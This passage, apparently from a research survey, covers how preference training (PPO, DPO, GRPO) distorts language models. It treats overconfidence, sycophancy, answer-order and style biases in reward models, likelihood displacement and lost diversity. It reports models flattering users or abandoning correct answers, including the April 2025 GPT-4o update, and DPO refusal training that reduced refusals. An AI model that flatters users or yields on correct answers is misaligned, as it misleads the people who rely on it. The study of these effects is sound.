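| | PPO with confidence questions | 55.4% | 41.1 points | 96.5% |
| | DPO | 55.7% | 39.5 points | 95.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, first SFT version | None | 51.5% | 42.6 points | 94.1% |
| | PPO | 54.1% | 41.1 points | 95.2% |
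| | PPO with confidence questions | 53.8% | 45.9 points | 99.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, second SFT version | None | 42.7% | 52.3 points | 95.0% |
| | DPO | 48.7% | 49.8 points | 98.4% |

Most of the overconfidence was there before preference training. The SFT models were right about half the time, but their stated confidence was already about 95%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes one possible source, which is that the language of certainty and doubt in training text varies with the subject as well as the writer's knowledge.

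Ordinary PPO and DPO both raised stated confidence further, by 0.5 to 3.4 points. On these averages, PPO made calibration worse only for Mistral, and only slightly, although Leng and colleagues describe it as making calibration worse. For both versions of Llama, accuracy rose more than confidence, so calibration error fell.

The rows for PPO with confidence questions are more informative, because the training prompts in ordinary PPO did not ask for a confidence score and so gave the reward model no scores to favour. When a quarter of the single-turn prompts did ask for one, Llama 3 8B claimed near-certainty almost every time, and its calibration error rose to 45.9 points. The policy therefore learned the reward model's bias when the training prompts asked for confidence scores.

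This may also explain a newer result from Lamparth and colleagues. They ran GRPO with the same Skywork reward model that penalised hedging heavily, and the policy's stated confidence changed only when they also penalised length. A bias found in tests of a reward model can therefore have no visible effect on a policy in one set-up and a large effect in another.

The DPO results do not show whether direct training is safer. For Mistral, DPO raised confidence about half as much as ordinary PPO did from the same starting model, but the two used different preference data. DPO produced a larger increase for Llama, but it started from a different SFT model than PPO did.

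Leng and colleagues reduced the bias in both PPO and DPO. For PPO, they fine-tuned the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones, then trained with the same confidence questions. Calibration error fell from 45.9 to 37.5 points for Llama and from 41.1 to 32.7 for Mistral. For DPO, they added the same two comparisons to the loss and trained the existing DPO models further. The error fell from 49.8 to 32.9 points for Llama and from 39.5 to 26.4 for Mistral.

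Part of the second improvement came from more training data, because ordinary DPO on the same extra pairs lowered Mistral's error to 32.5 points. It made little difference for Llama, whose error was 48.8 points, so most of Llama's improvement came from the confidence comparisons. These comparisons treat every chosen answer as deserving high confidence, although it may only be the better of two wrong answers.

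### Answer position and the style of particular models

The other two biases in *One Bias After Another* are less obvious to a reader. To test for position bias, the researchers listed the possible answers in the question and changed only the place of the correct one. This kind of position bias differs from the better-known tendency of LLM judges to favour whichever of two complete answers they see first.

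All five reward models were sensitive to the order of the answer options. When the options appeared in a sentence, the four recent models tended to be more accurate if the correct option came first, while an older model based on DeBERTa did better if it came last. The effect varied widely by subject. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracy gap between first and last place was 24.3 points on mathematics questions but only 1.8 on MMLU. A policy could learn this bias only from prompts that offer a choice of answers, which make up a small part of ordinary chat. The researchers did not test whether policies learn it.

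To measure sensitivity to a model's writing style, they calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers was under ten language models, then compared each model's figure with the median of the others. A high value means that the text is unusually typical of that model. For each reward model, the correlations between these values and the rewards were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute size, but they reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Style could therefore account for about 1% of the variance in reward rank on average, and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases.

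The correlations do not prove that reward models score a style higher for its own sake, because answers typical of a strong model may also be better. If the bias is real, it could affect GRPO and offline DPO differently. In GRPO, all the answers in a group come from the same policy, so a style bonus they all share cancels out, and the bias can act only through style differences within the group. Preference datasets often pair answers from different models, so the bonus can decide which answer is labelled as chosen. Offline DPO would then train the policy towards the favoured model's style.

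## Why do preference-trained models agree with their users, and does the algorithm matter?

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The usual explanation is that people prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their preferences learns to agree. Much of the early evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH on 23 features, including truthfulness and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict from these features which answer people had chosen.

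The regression predicted the preferred answer in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on prompts in which the user states a misconception. It scored a convincing answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. These figures are close to a worst case, because each false answer was the one that another Anthropic reward model scored highest out of 4,096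 attempts. The 95% figure probably also reflects a preference for fuller answers, since the bare corrections gave no supporting detail.

Crowd-workers usually preferred the explained correction too, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They were not the users who held these beliefs, and they could not look anything up, so their mistakes probably came more from persuasive writing than from a wish to be flattered.

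Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N selection made answers less likely to follow the user's wrong suggestions or repeat the user's mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat the user's mistakes and to bias its feedback towards what the user wanted to hear. The model was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

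### How strongly do people prefer agreement?

Agreeing with the user is often right, so a preference for agreement is not always a bias. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore graded how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The last two columns below show, in percentage points, how much more often the chosen answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

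| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 35.5% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties aside, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. In HH, much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved agreement. But a reward model can still learn from such pairs to reward agreement in general.

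Chatbot Arena is the exception, because its gap is largest where the user was wrong. Its voters judge answers to their own prompts, which may make them more receptive to agreement. That explanation would fit a conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) that labels are more biased when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't test the conjecture directly.

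For personal advice, the preference seems to be mostly about tone. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025) examined 1,404 requests for advice from three preference datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

### From biased comparisons to a more agreeable policy

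Shapira and colleagues work out when preferences like these make a policy more sycophantic. Take a prompt that expresses a false belief, and let $A(y)$ be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, so the change in the rate of agreement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

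Agreement becomes more common if, among the reference model's own answers, those that agree tend to have larger values of $e^{r/\beta}$. If the reference model agrees with probability $p$, the formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A]-p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average over correcting ones. When β is large, so that training changes the policy only a little, this is approximately

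$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,(\bar r_1-\bar r_0)$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards of the two groups. The direction of the change then depends only on which group has the higher average reward.

The next step traces this gap back to the labels. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the judges' choices, the gap in average reward is the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one:

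$$\bar r_1-\bar r_0=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right]$$

Suppose judges prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in every such pair. The gap is then 0.20. If the reference model endorses the false belief 30% of the time, the optimal policy endorses it 34% of the time with β = 1 and 76% with β = 0.1.

The average log-odds can have the opposite sign from what the overall win rate suggests. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are persuasive and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so crude that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but the crude ones score so badly that the average reward for agreeing is 0.09 lower than for correcting. Very weak training, with β above about 10, would make agreement slightly less common. With β = 0.1, the policy would drop the crude answers, favour the persuasive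 ones and endorse the false belief 96% of the time. The gap in average reward can therefore be a poor predictor of the effect of strong optimisation.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. Among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum. Training would reach it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief:

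$$r_{\text{corr}}=r-\lambda A,\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the 55% example, a λ of 0.20 cancels the gap and returns the agreement rate to 30%. The penalty would not remove sycophancy already in the reference model. It also needs a reliable way to detect both agreement and false beliefs, and the paper doesn't test it in training. Like other corrections for a single bias, it could shift optimization pressure to another bias, as Lamparth and colleagues warn.

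### Does the argument depend on reinforcement learning?

The paper is about RLHF, but its main result uses only the formula for the optimal policy, which DPO shares in theory. Any method that reaches this optimum would amplify a preference for agreement by the same amount. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N sampling, where a power of the answer's reward rank replaces $e^{r/\beta}$.

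In practice, the methods can still produce different results, because offline DPO may never train on answers like those the policy generates, and losses such as SimPO have a different optimum.

The paper's experiments used best-of-N sampling and PPO. The researchers wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Increasing N in best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

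A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic than its SFT starting point. The reward gaps don't fully explain this, since corrective answers got the higher reward on most prompts. The gaps may partly reflect differences in style, because the two sets of answers came from different instructions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy from preference training involved reinforcement learning. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

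The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account isolates the effect of the ratings.

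OpenAI's checks failed partly because they relied on similar signals. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy specifically.

OpenAI's explanation does not involve the reinforcement-learning algorithm. A direct method such as KTO, which trains on good-or-bad labels, could have learned from the same ratings. A smaller experiment also suggests that the reward matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran GRPO on Llama 3.2 3B with LLM judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and social harmony. They chose these values because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the values had produced only 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them.

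### DPO as a cause of sycophancy

DPO can make a model much more sycophantic even when the training pairs contain no obvious flattery. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) studied OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published training data and checkpoints. After the model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, the user challenged it, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or telling it to admit its mistake. OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

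Most of the increase came from pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gave in to such challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

The labels showed no general preference for agreement that would explain this. An LLM judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry argument above, such labels should have reduced sycophancy.

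Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns the difference between its two teachers. If one model writes all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_{\text{chosen model}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{rejected model}}(y\mid x)}$$

This reward favours anything the first model is more likely to write than the second. It can therefore favour giving way when a user challenges an answer, even if the training pairs contain almost no challenges. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log-ratio of their sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Larger models were often more sycophantic, so some of this relationship could reflect the gap in ability between the teachers.

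KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two versions of anchored preference optimisation (APO) all produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the contrast with the rejected answers seems to matter. But the study didn't train a reward model on the same pairs and then run reinforcement learning. A reward model could learn the same difference between the teachers, so these results don't show that PPO would avoid the problem.

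Removing individual pairs didn't help, even the 60,000 that seemed most responsible. Mixing the teachers worked better. When GPT-4.1 chose the winning and losing answers from a pool of 23 models, training on those pairs produced less than half the effect of the full dataset.

### Sycophancy before preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller effects from direct methods. It tested three open models after each stage of training. SmolLM3 used APO, while OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 used DPO followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses.

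| Test | Model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
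| | OLMo 3 7B | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. SFT had a larger effect on social sycophancy, raising it 27 to 35 points above the level of the pre-trained models. The largest increase after SFT came from OLMo 3's final stage of reinforcement learning, rather than from DPO or APO. That stage raised the model's agreement with users' opinions by almost 12 points.

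DPO raised the rate at which OLMo 3 gave up correct answers by only 3 percentage points in the study by Yang and colleagues, compared with 20 in the study by Blank and colleagues. The higher starting rate in Yang's study doesn't explain the gap, because DPO multiplied the odds of giving way by about 1.15 there and 3.5 in Blank's. The tests were also quite different. Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals, while Blank and colleagues challenged the model once and told it to give only a short answer, which left no room to defend its original answer.

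Both studies found that Tülu 3 gave up correct answers slightly less often after DPO. The answers in its DPO data came from a mixed pool of models. When Blank and colleagues replaced them with answers from the two Qwen3 models, sycophancy more than doubled. DPO's effect therefore depends heavily on which models wrote the answers.

### Training a model on one group's opinions

DPO can also train a model to express the opinions of a particular group. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, 2026) did this for 13 American groups, including Democrats and Republicans, with four starting models. In each training pair, the chosen answer argued for the group's most common response to a survey question, and the rejected answer argued for a different one. They then tested the models for sycophancy on prompts that didn't indicate the user's group.

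DPO-trained models matched the target group's opinions better than models trained with SFT on the same data. On questions where the groups disagreed, DPO-trained models picked their own group's answer 40.6% of the time, compared with 37.7% after SFT and 29.1% before training. DPO also caused smaller shifts on measures of clearly harmful sycophancy, such as accepting a wrong answer that the user suggests.

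This seems to conflict with the finding that DPO spreads more sycophancy than SFT. One possible reason is that the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote both the chosen and the rejected answers, so the pairs contained no difference between teachers for DPO to amplify. The study didn't test this explanation.

The effects varied by group and by type of sycophancy, often in opposite directions. A model could become less accommodating in tone while conceding more often on substance. Averaging the measures hides much of this variation. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare DPO with reinforcement learning.

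### DPO as a remedy

DPO can also reduce sycophancy. Training OLMo 3 on the swapped Qwen3 pairs cut the rate at which it gave up correct answers from 12% to 0.6%, but it also trained the model to prefer the answers of a much weaker model. A developer would need pairs whose chosen answers are less sycophantic than the rejected ones and at least as good.

Cheng and colleagues tested several prompts and supervised fine-tuning as remedies for social sycophancy. Emotional validation and indirect language were easier to reduce than accepting the user's framing, endorsing bad behaviour or suggesting only ways to cope. When told to challenge the framing, GPT-4o often did so only superficially. Researchers have since tried both DPO and rewriting prompts in the third person, with mixed results.

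Instructions to be critical can also make a model find fault where there is none. Cheng and colleagues had models judge posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When asked for direct advice, "even if critical", one Llama 4 model excused 8% of the people the forum had blamed, down from 34%. But it also blamed 77% of those the forum had cleared, up from 38%, and its overall accuracy fell.

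Training against a sycophancy score could cause the same problem. *FIGS* (2026) criticises ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, because warmth raises a reply's sycophancy score even when the reply reaches the right conclusion. Replies written to be as cold as possible passed the benchmark, but most failed a separate test of whether they acknowledged the user's feelings appropriately. If a developer used such scores to choose the winners in preference pairs, DPO could teach a model to be cold instead of honest.

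## Do direct methods have biases of their own, and do they keep answers varied?

DPO can change a model in ways no labeler asked for, because its loss depends only on the relative probability of the chosen and rejected answers. Training lowers the loss by making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model, whether or not the chosen answer becomes more probable outright.

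Suppose a prompt calls for a one-word answer, and the reference model gives the chosen and rejected words a probability of 40% each. The table shows two trained policies with the same DPO loss at β = 0.1.

| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | All other answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.69 |
| First trained policy | 70% | 7% | 23% | 0.58 |
| Second trained policy | 10% | 1% | 89% | 0.58 |

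Both trained policies make the chosen word ten times as probable as the rejected one, but the second has moved 69 percentage points of probability to words that nobody compared. This shift is an extreme case of likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the chosen answer falls during direct preference training.

Displacement does little harm if the probability moves to answers about as good as the chosen one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the probability can also move to answers with the opposite meaning. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and trained three small models with DPO on one prompt at a time. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 96% to 27%, and variants of "Yes" gained probability. When it was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability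 of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. These are the largest drops during training, averaged over ten prompts. IPO gave similar results.

### How preferring "No" can produce "Yes"

A language model represents the text so far as a vector and each token in its vocabulary as another vector. The inner product of the text's vector and a token's vector is that token's raw score, which the model converts into a probability. A DPO step moves the text's vector towards the chosen token's vector and away from the rejected token's.

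For example, these vectors might contain only one number, which measures negativity: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives −1, so a step that favours "No" over "Never" moves the text's vector towards agreement. A step of size one lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, but raises the score of "Yes" by 1.

| Steps | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" |
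|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| 3 | 4% | under 0.1% | 96% |

"No" gains on "Never" at every step, as the loss demands, while "Yes" takes over. Real vectors have many more dimensions, and training also changes the tokens' own vectors. But the analysis by Razin and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion, that displacement is worse when the model represents the chosen and rejected answers similarly. For longer answers, they measure this with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

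$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_{w,k},\; \sum_{k} h_{l,k} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h_{w,k} \Big\|^2$$

Here $h_{w,k}$ and $h_{l,k}$ are the model's vectors at position $k$ of the chosen and rejected answers. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed between groups. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Pal and colleagues had earlier attributed displacement to pairs whose texts differ by only a few edits, but the number of edits didn't predict it in this test.

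The CHES score also depends on length. Vectors from different answers nearly always have a positive inner product, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms and raises the score. Discarding high-scoring pairs would therefore tend to remove those with longer rejected answers and leave data that favour longer answers. Razin and colleagues avoid this by filtering with a length-normalised score.

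### Refusal training that reduces refusals

The same researchers tested whether displacement could undo safety training. Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct each wrote two answers to each unsafe prompt. A judge labelled refusals as better than other answers, and a small reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the only aim of the training was to make the models refuse.

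In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", the model learned to prefer one refusal to another and became less likely to give either. Training only on pairs of compliant answers had the same effect.

Pairs like these contain no information about whether refusing is better than complying. *BA-DPO* proves that DPO's loss stays the same when the rewards of both answers in each pair change by the same amount. If every pair compared two refusals, lowering the reward of every refusal by ten points would fit the labels equally well. A separate reward model trained on the same pairs would have this gap too. But in online reinforcement learning, the policy would sample some harmful answers, and the KL penalty would discourage it from giving them more often unless the reward model scored them highly.

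Razin and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answers, which Pal and colleagues had also proposed, stopped the refusal rate from falling. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised the refusal rate further. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusals fell again when more were kept. This filtering discards at least 85% of the data, and it may be unnecessary in ordinary chat training, where DPO usually improves answers and displacement is probably often benign.

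### Policies that favour answers nobody compared

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that every policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that other policies minimise it too. Their example resembles the earlier one with answers A, B and C, except that the data contain only one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second, and the reference model never gives the third. Any policy that never gives the second answer minimises the DPO loss, including one that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time. The KL-penalised objective excludes that policy, because the penalty for giving an answer that the reference model never gives is infinite.

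The protection is weaker in a real language model, which gives every possible answer some probability. Suppose the reference model gives the third answer 1% and splits the rest equally. With β = 0.1, the optimal RLHF policy would also give it about 90% of the time if the reward model scored it 0.61 above the first. Under Bradley–Terry, that gap corresponds to a predicted win rate of only 65% over the first. So with the KL penalty, the policy drifts to an unseen answer only if the reward model overrates it, but at low β quite a small error can be enough.

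Xu and colleagues also ran a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer from 11% to 23%, even though that answer was missing from the data. The reward model overrated some missing answers too, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

Their tests on Llama 2 7B used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The researchers preferred the more helpful answer when both were safe, and the safer answer otherwise. Each of the two filters in the table builds on the row above it.

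| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO from that model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after more SFT, on safe answers from the dataset | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |

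Extra SFT helped because it brought the reference model closer to the answers in the data. Xu and colleagues think filtering helped because it removed noisy or controversial pairs. Likelihood displacement could also explain part of the benefit, since the filters removed pairs whose answers were both safe or both unsafe. Iterative DPO became as safe as PPO but was much less helpful.

DPO failed worst in competitive programming. After DPO on correct and incorrect programs, a 34-billion-parameter model solved none of the test problems and often wrote meaningless code. It had solved 15.2% before DPO, and PPO instead raised this to 22.4%. Iterative DPO reached only 3.2%, even though test cases supplied nearly perfect labels, so poor coverage of the model's own answers can't be the whole explanation.

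PPO also needed careful tuning. On the easiest problems in another programming benchmark, the researchers' first version scored 18.0%, below the SFT model's 38.6%. Larger batches, normalised advantages and a slowly updated reference model raised its score to 44.4%. The results show that well-tuned PPO can beat DPO by a lot, but similar effort might also have improved DPO.

### When DPO and reinforcement learning coincide

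Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the reference model is good enough. Let $\delta$ be the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. For the optimal RLHF policy,

$$\delta^* = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the true difference in reward. If the reference model favours the rejected answer strongly enough, $\delta^*$ is negative and the optimal policy still gives that answer more often. With a 55% preference and β = 0.1, this happens when the reference model makes the rejected answer more than 7.4 times as probable as the chosen one.

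Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF then pursue different objectives. The algebra doesn't fully support this, because a DPO policy that fits the Bradley–Terry probabilities exactly has the same $\delta^*$ as the RLHF policy, whether positive or negative. In such cases, both methods would leave the rejected answer more probable than the chosen one.

The paper also argues that DPO can get stuck before the chosen answer becomes more probable than the rejected one, because its updates weaken as the gap in implicit reward grows. If the chosen answer's log-probability starts 20 below the rejected answer's and β is 0.1, the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to 0.12 by the time the two are equally probable, which would slow training but not stop it.

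The proposed remedy, constrained preference optimisation, adds a term that encourages the policy to raise the absolute probability of the chosen answer. Yang and colleagues report better benchmark results than with earlier methods. But long answers are usually much less probable than short ones, so a constraint on total probability could push the policy hardest towards long chosen answers, and the method needs a separate test for length bias.

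Data coverage matters more in practice. Raheja and Pochhi summarise theoretical results showing that offline methods such as DPO need data that cover the answers of every policy training might consider. Online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the best policy's answers, because it generates new answers during training. DPO also satisfies the KL constraint only at its optimum, so the constraint doesn't restrict the policy during training.

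HyPO, a hybrid method, trains on the usual offline pairs but adds a KL penalty measured on the policy's new answers. In the three-answer example, that penalty would rule out the policy that gives the third answer 90% of the time. HyPO needs no reward model, but unlike DPO, it has to generate text during training.

### Why both families can narrow a model's answers

Preference training can also make a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. One cause is the same amplification by 1/β that turns a slight bias into a strong one. Suppose 70% of people prefer an answer about apples, 30% prefer one about oranges, and the reference model gives each equally often. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy for both RLHF and DPO gives the apple answer 99.98% of the time.

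Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this preference collapse. They focus on a second cause, the reference model:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If people are evenly split but the reference model chooses apples 95% of the time, the optimal policy does too. A perfect reward model wouldn't help, because the imbalance comes from the KL penalty.

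Removing the penalty would reduce variety further, because the policy would then give only the answer with the highest reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse mainly to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, find that weak penalties and equal rewards tend to produce a narrow optimum. This holds for both the usual KL penalty and the forward version, which swaps the two distributions and which researchers commonly expect to preserve variety. Better optimisation alone can't restore variety when the optimum itself is narrow. A larger β preserves more of the reference model's variety, but also more of its imbalances.

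Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus of $-\log\pi(y \mid x)$, which makes the optimal policy match people's preferences exactly. On its own, the bonus also encourages gibberish, so their practical version applies it only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model. With Llama 2 7B and β = 1, their measure of mismatch with the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57.

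However, the method also made answers much longer, probably because each additional token can add to the bonus. With β = 0.1, answers averaged 207 to 256 tokens, compared with 131 under the ordinary KL penalty. Diversity, as measured by entropy, was no higher, at 0.82 to 0.90 compared with 0.92, so matching the reward model more closely didn't make the text more varied.

Their mismatch measure is also hard to interpret because it compares the probabilities of two particular answers. They point out that differences in length can make one answer far more probable than the other. A policy could express two opinions equally often and still give very different probabilities to one particular wording of each.

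### Raters' taste for typical text

Labels can reduce variety too, if raters prefer familiar wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model it as

$$r = u + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$$

Here $u$ is the answer's true quality, and α is the strength of the bias. The researchers measure how typical a text is by the probability a base model gives it. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset that also rates overall helpfulness. More typical answers had higher helpfulness ratings, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. Typical text may also be clearer, so some of this preference could be justified.

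Putting the biased reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,u/\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, the policy is therefore more likely to produce those the reference model was more likely to produce. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. If the reference model produces one joke twice as often as another equally good one, the optimal policy produces it about 100 times as often as the other.

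This probably exaggerates the effect for longer answers, because the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total. For answers of 100 tokens, the equivalent α is about 0.0057, which gives an exponent of 1.06 and leaves the odds at about 2.1 to 1. The ratings are good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but much weaker evidence of how much variety training removes.

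Since this bias is in the labels, skipping reinforcement learning doesn't avoid it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that more data wouldn't remove it either, because even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve the raters' taste.

### Which training stage loses the most variety?

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning after each training stage of three versions of OLMo 3 7B. The Think version learned to reason from the outputs of two models, while the Instruct version's SFT data came from more sources. RL-Zero was trained without SFT or DPO. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

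| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused the largest losses of variety, and DPO removed more than reinforcement learning did in both versions that used DPO. But the effects of both DPO and reinforcement learning depended heavily on earlier training. DPO had little variety left to remove from the Think version. On school mathematics, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety from the Instruct version, more than any other stage after SFT removed on any task.

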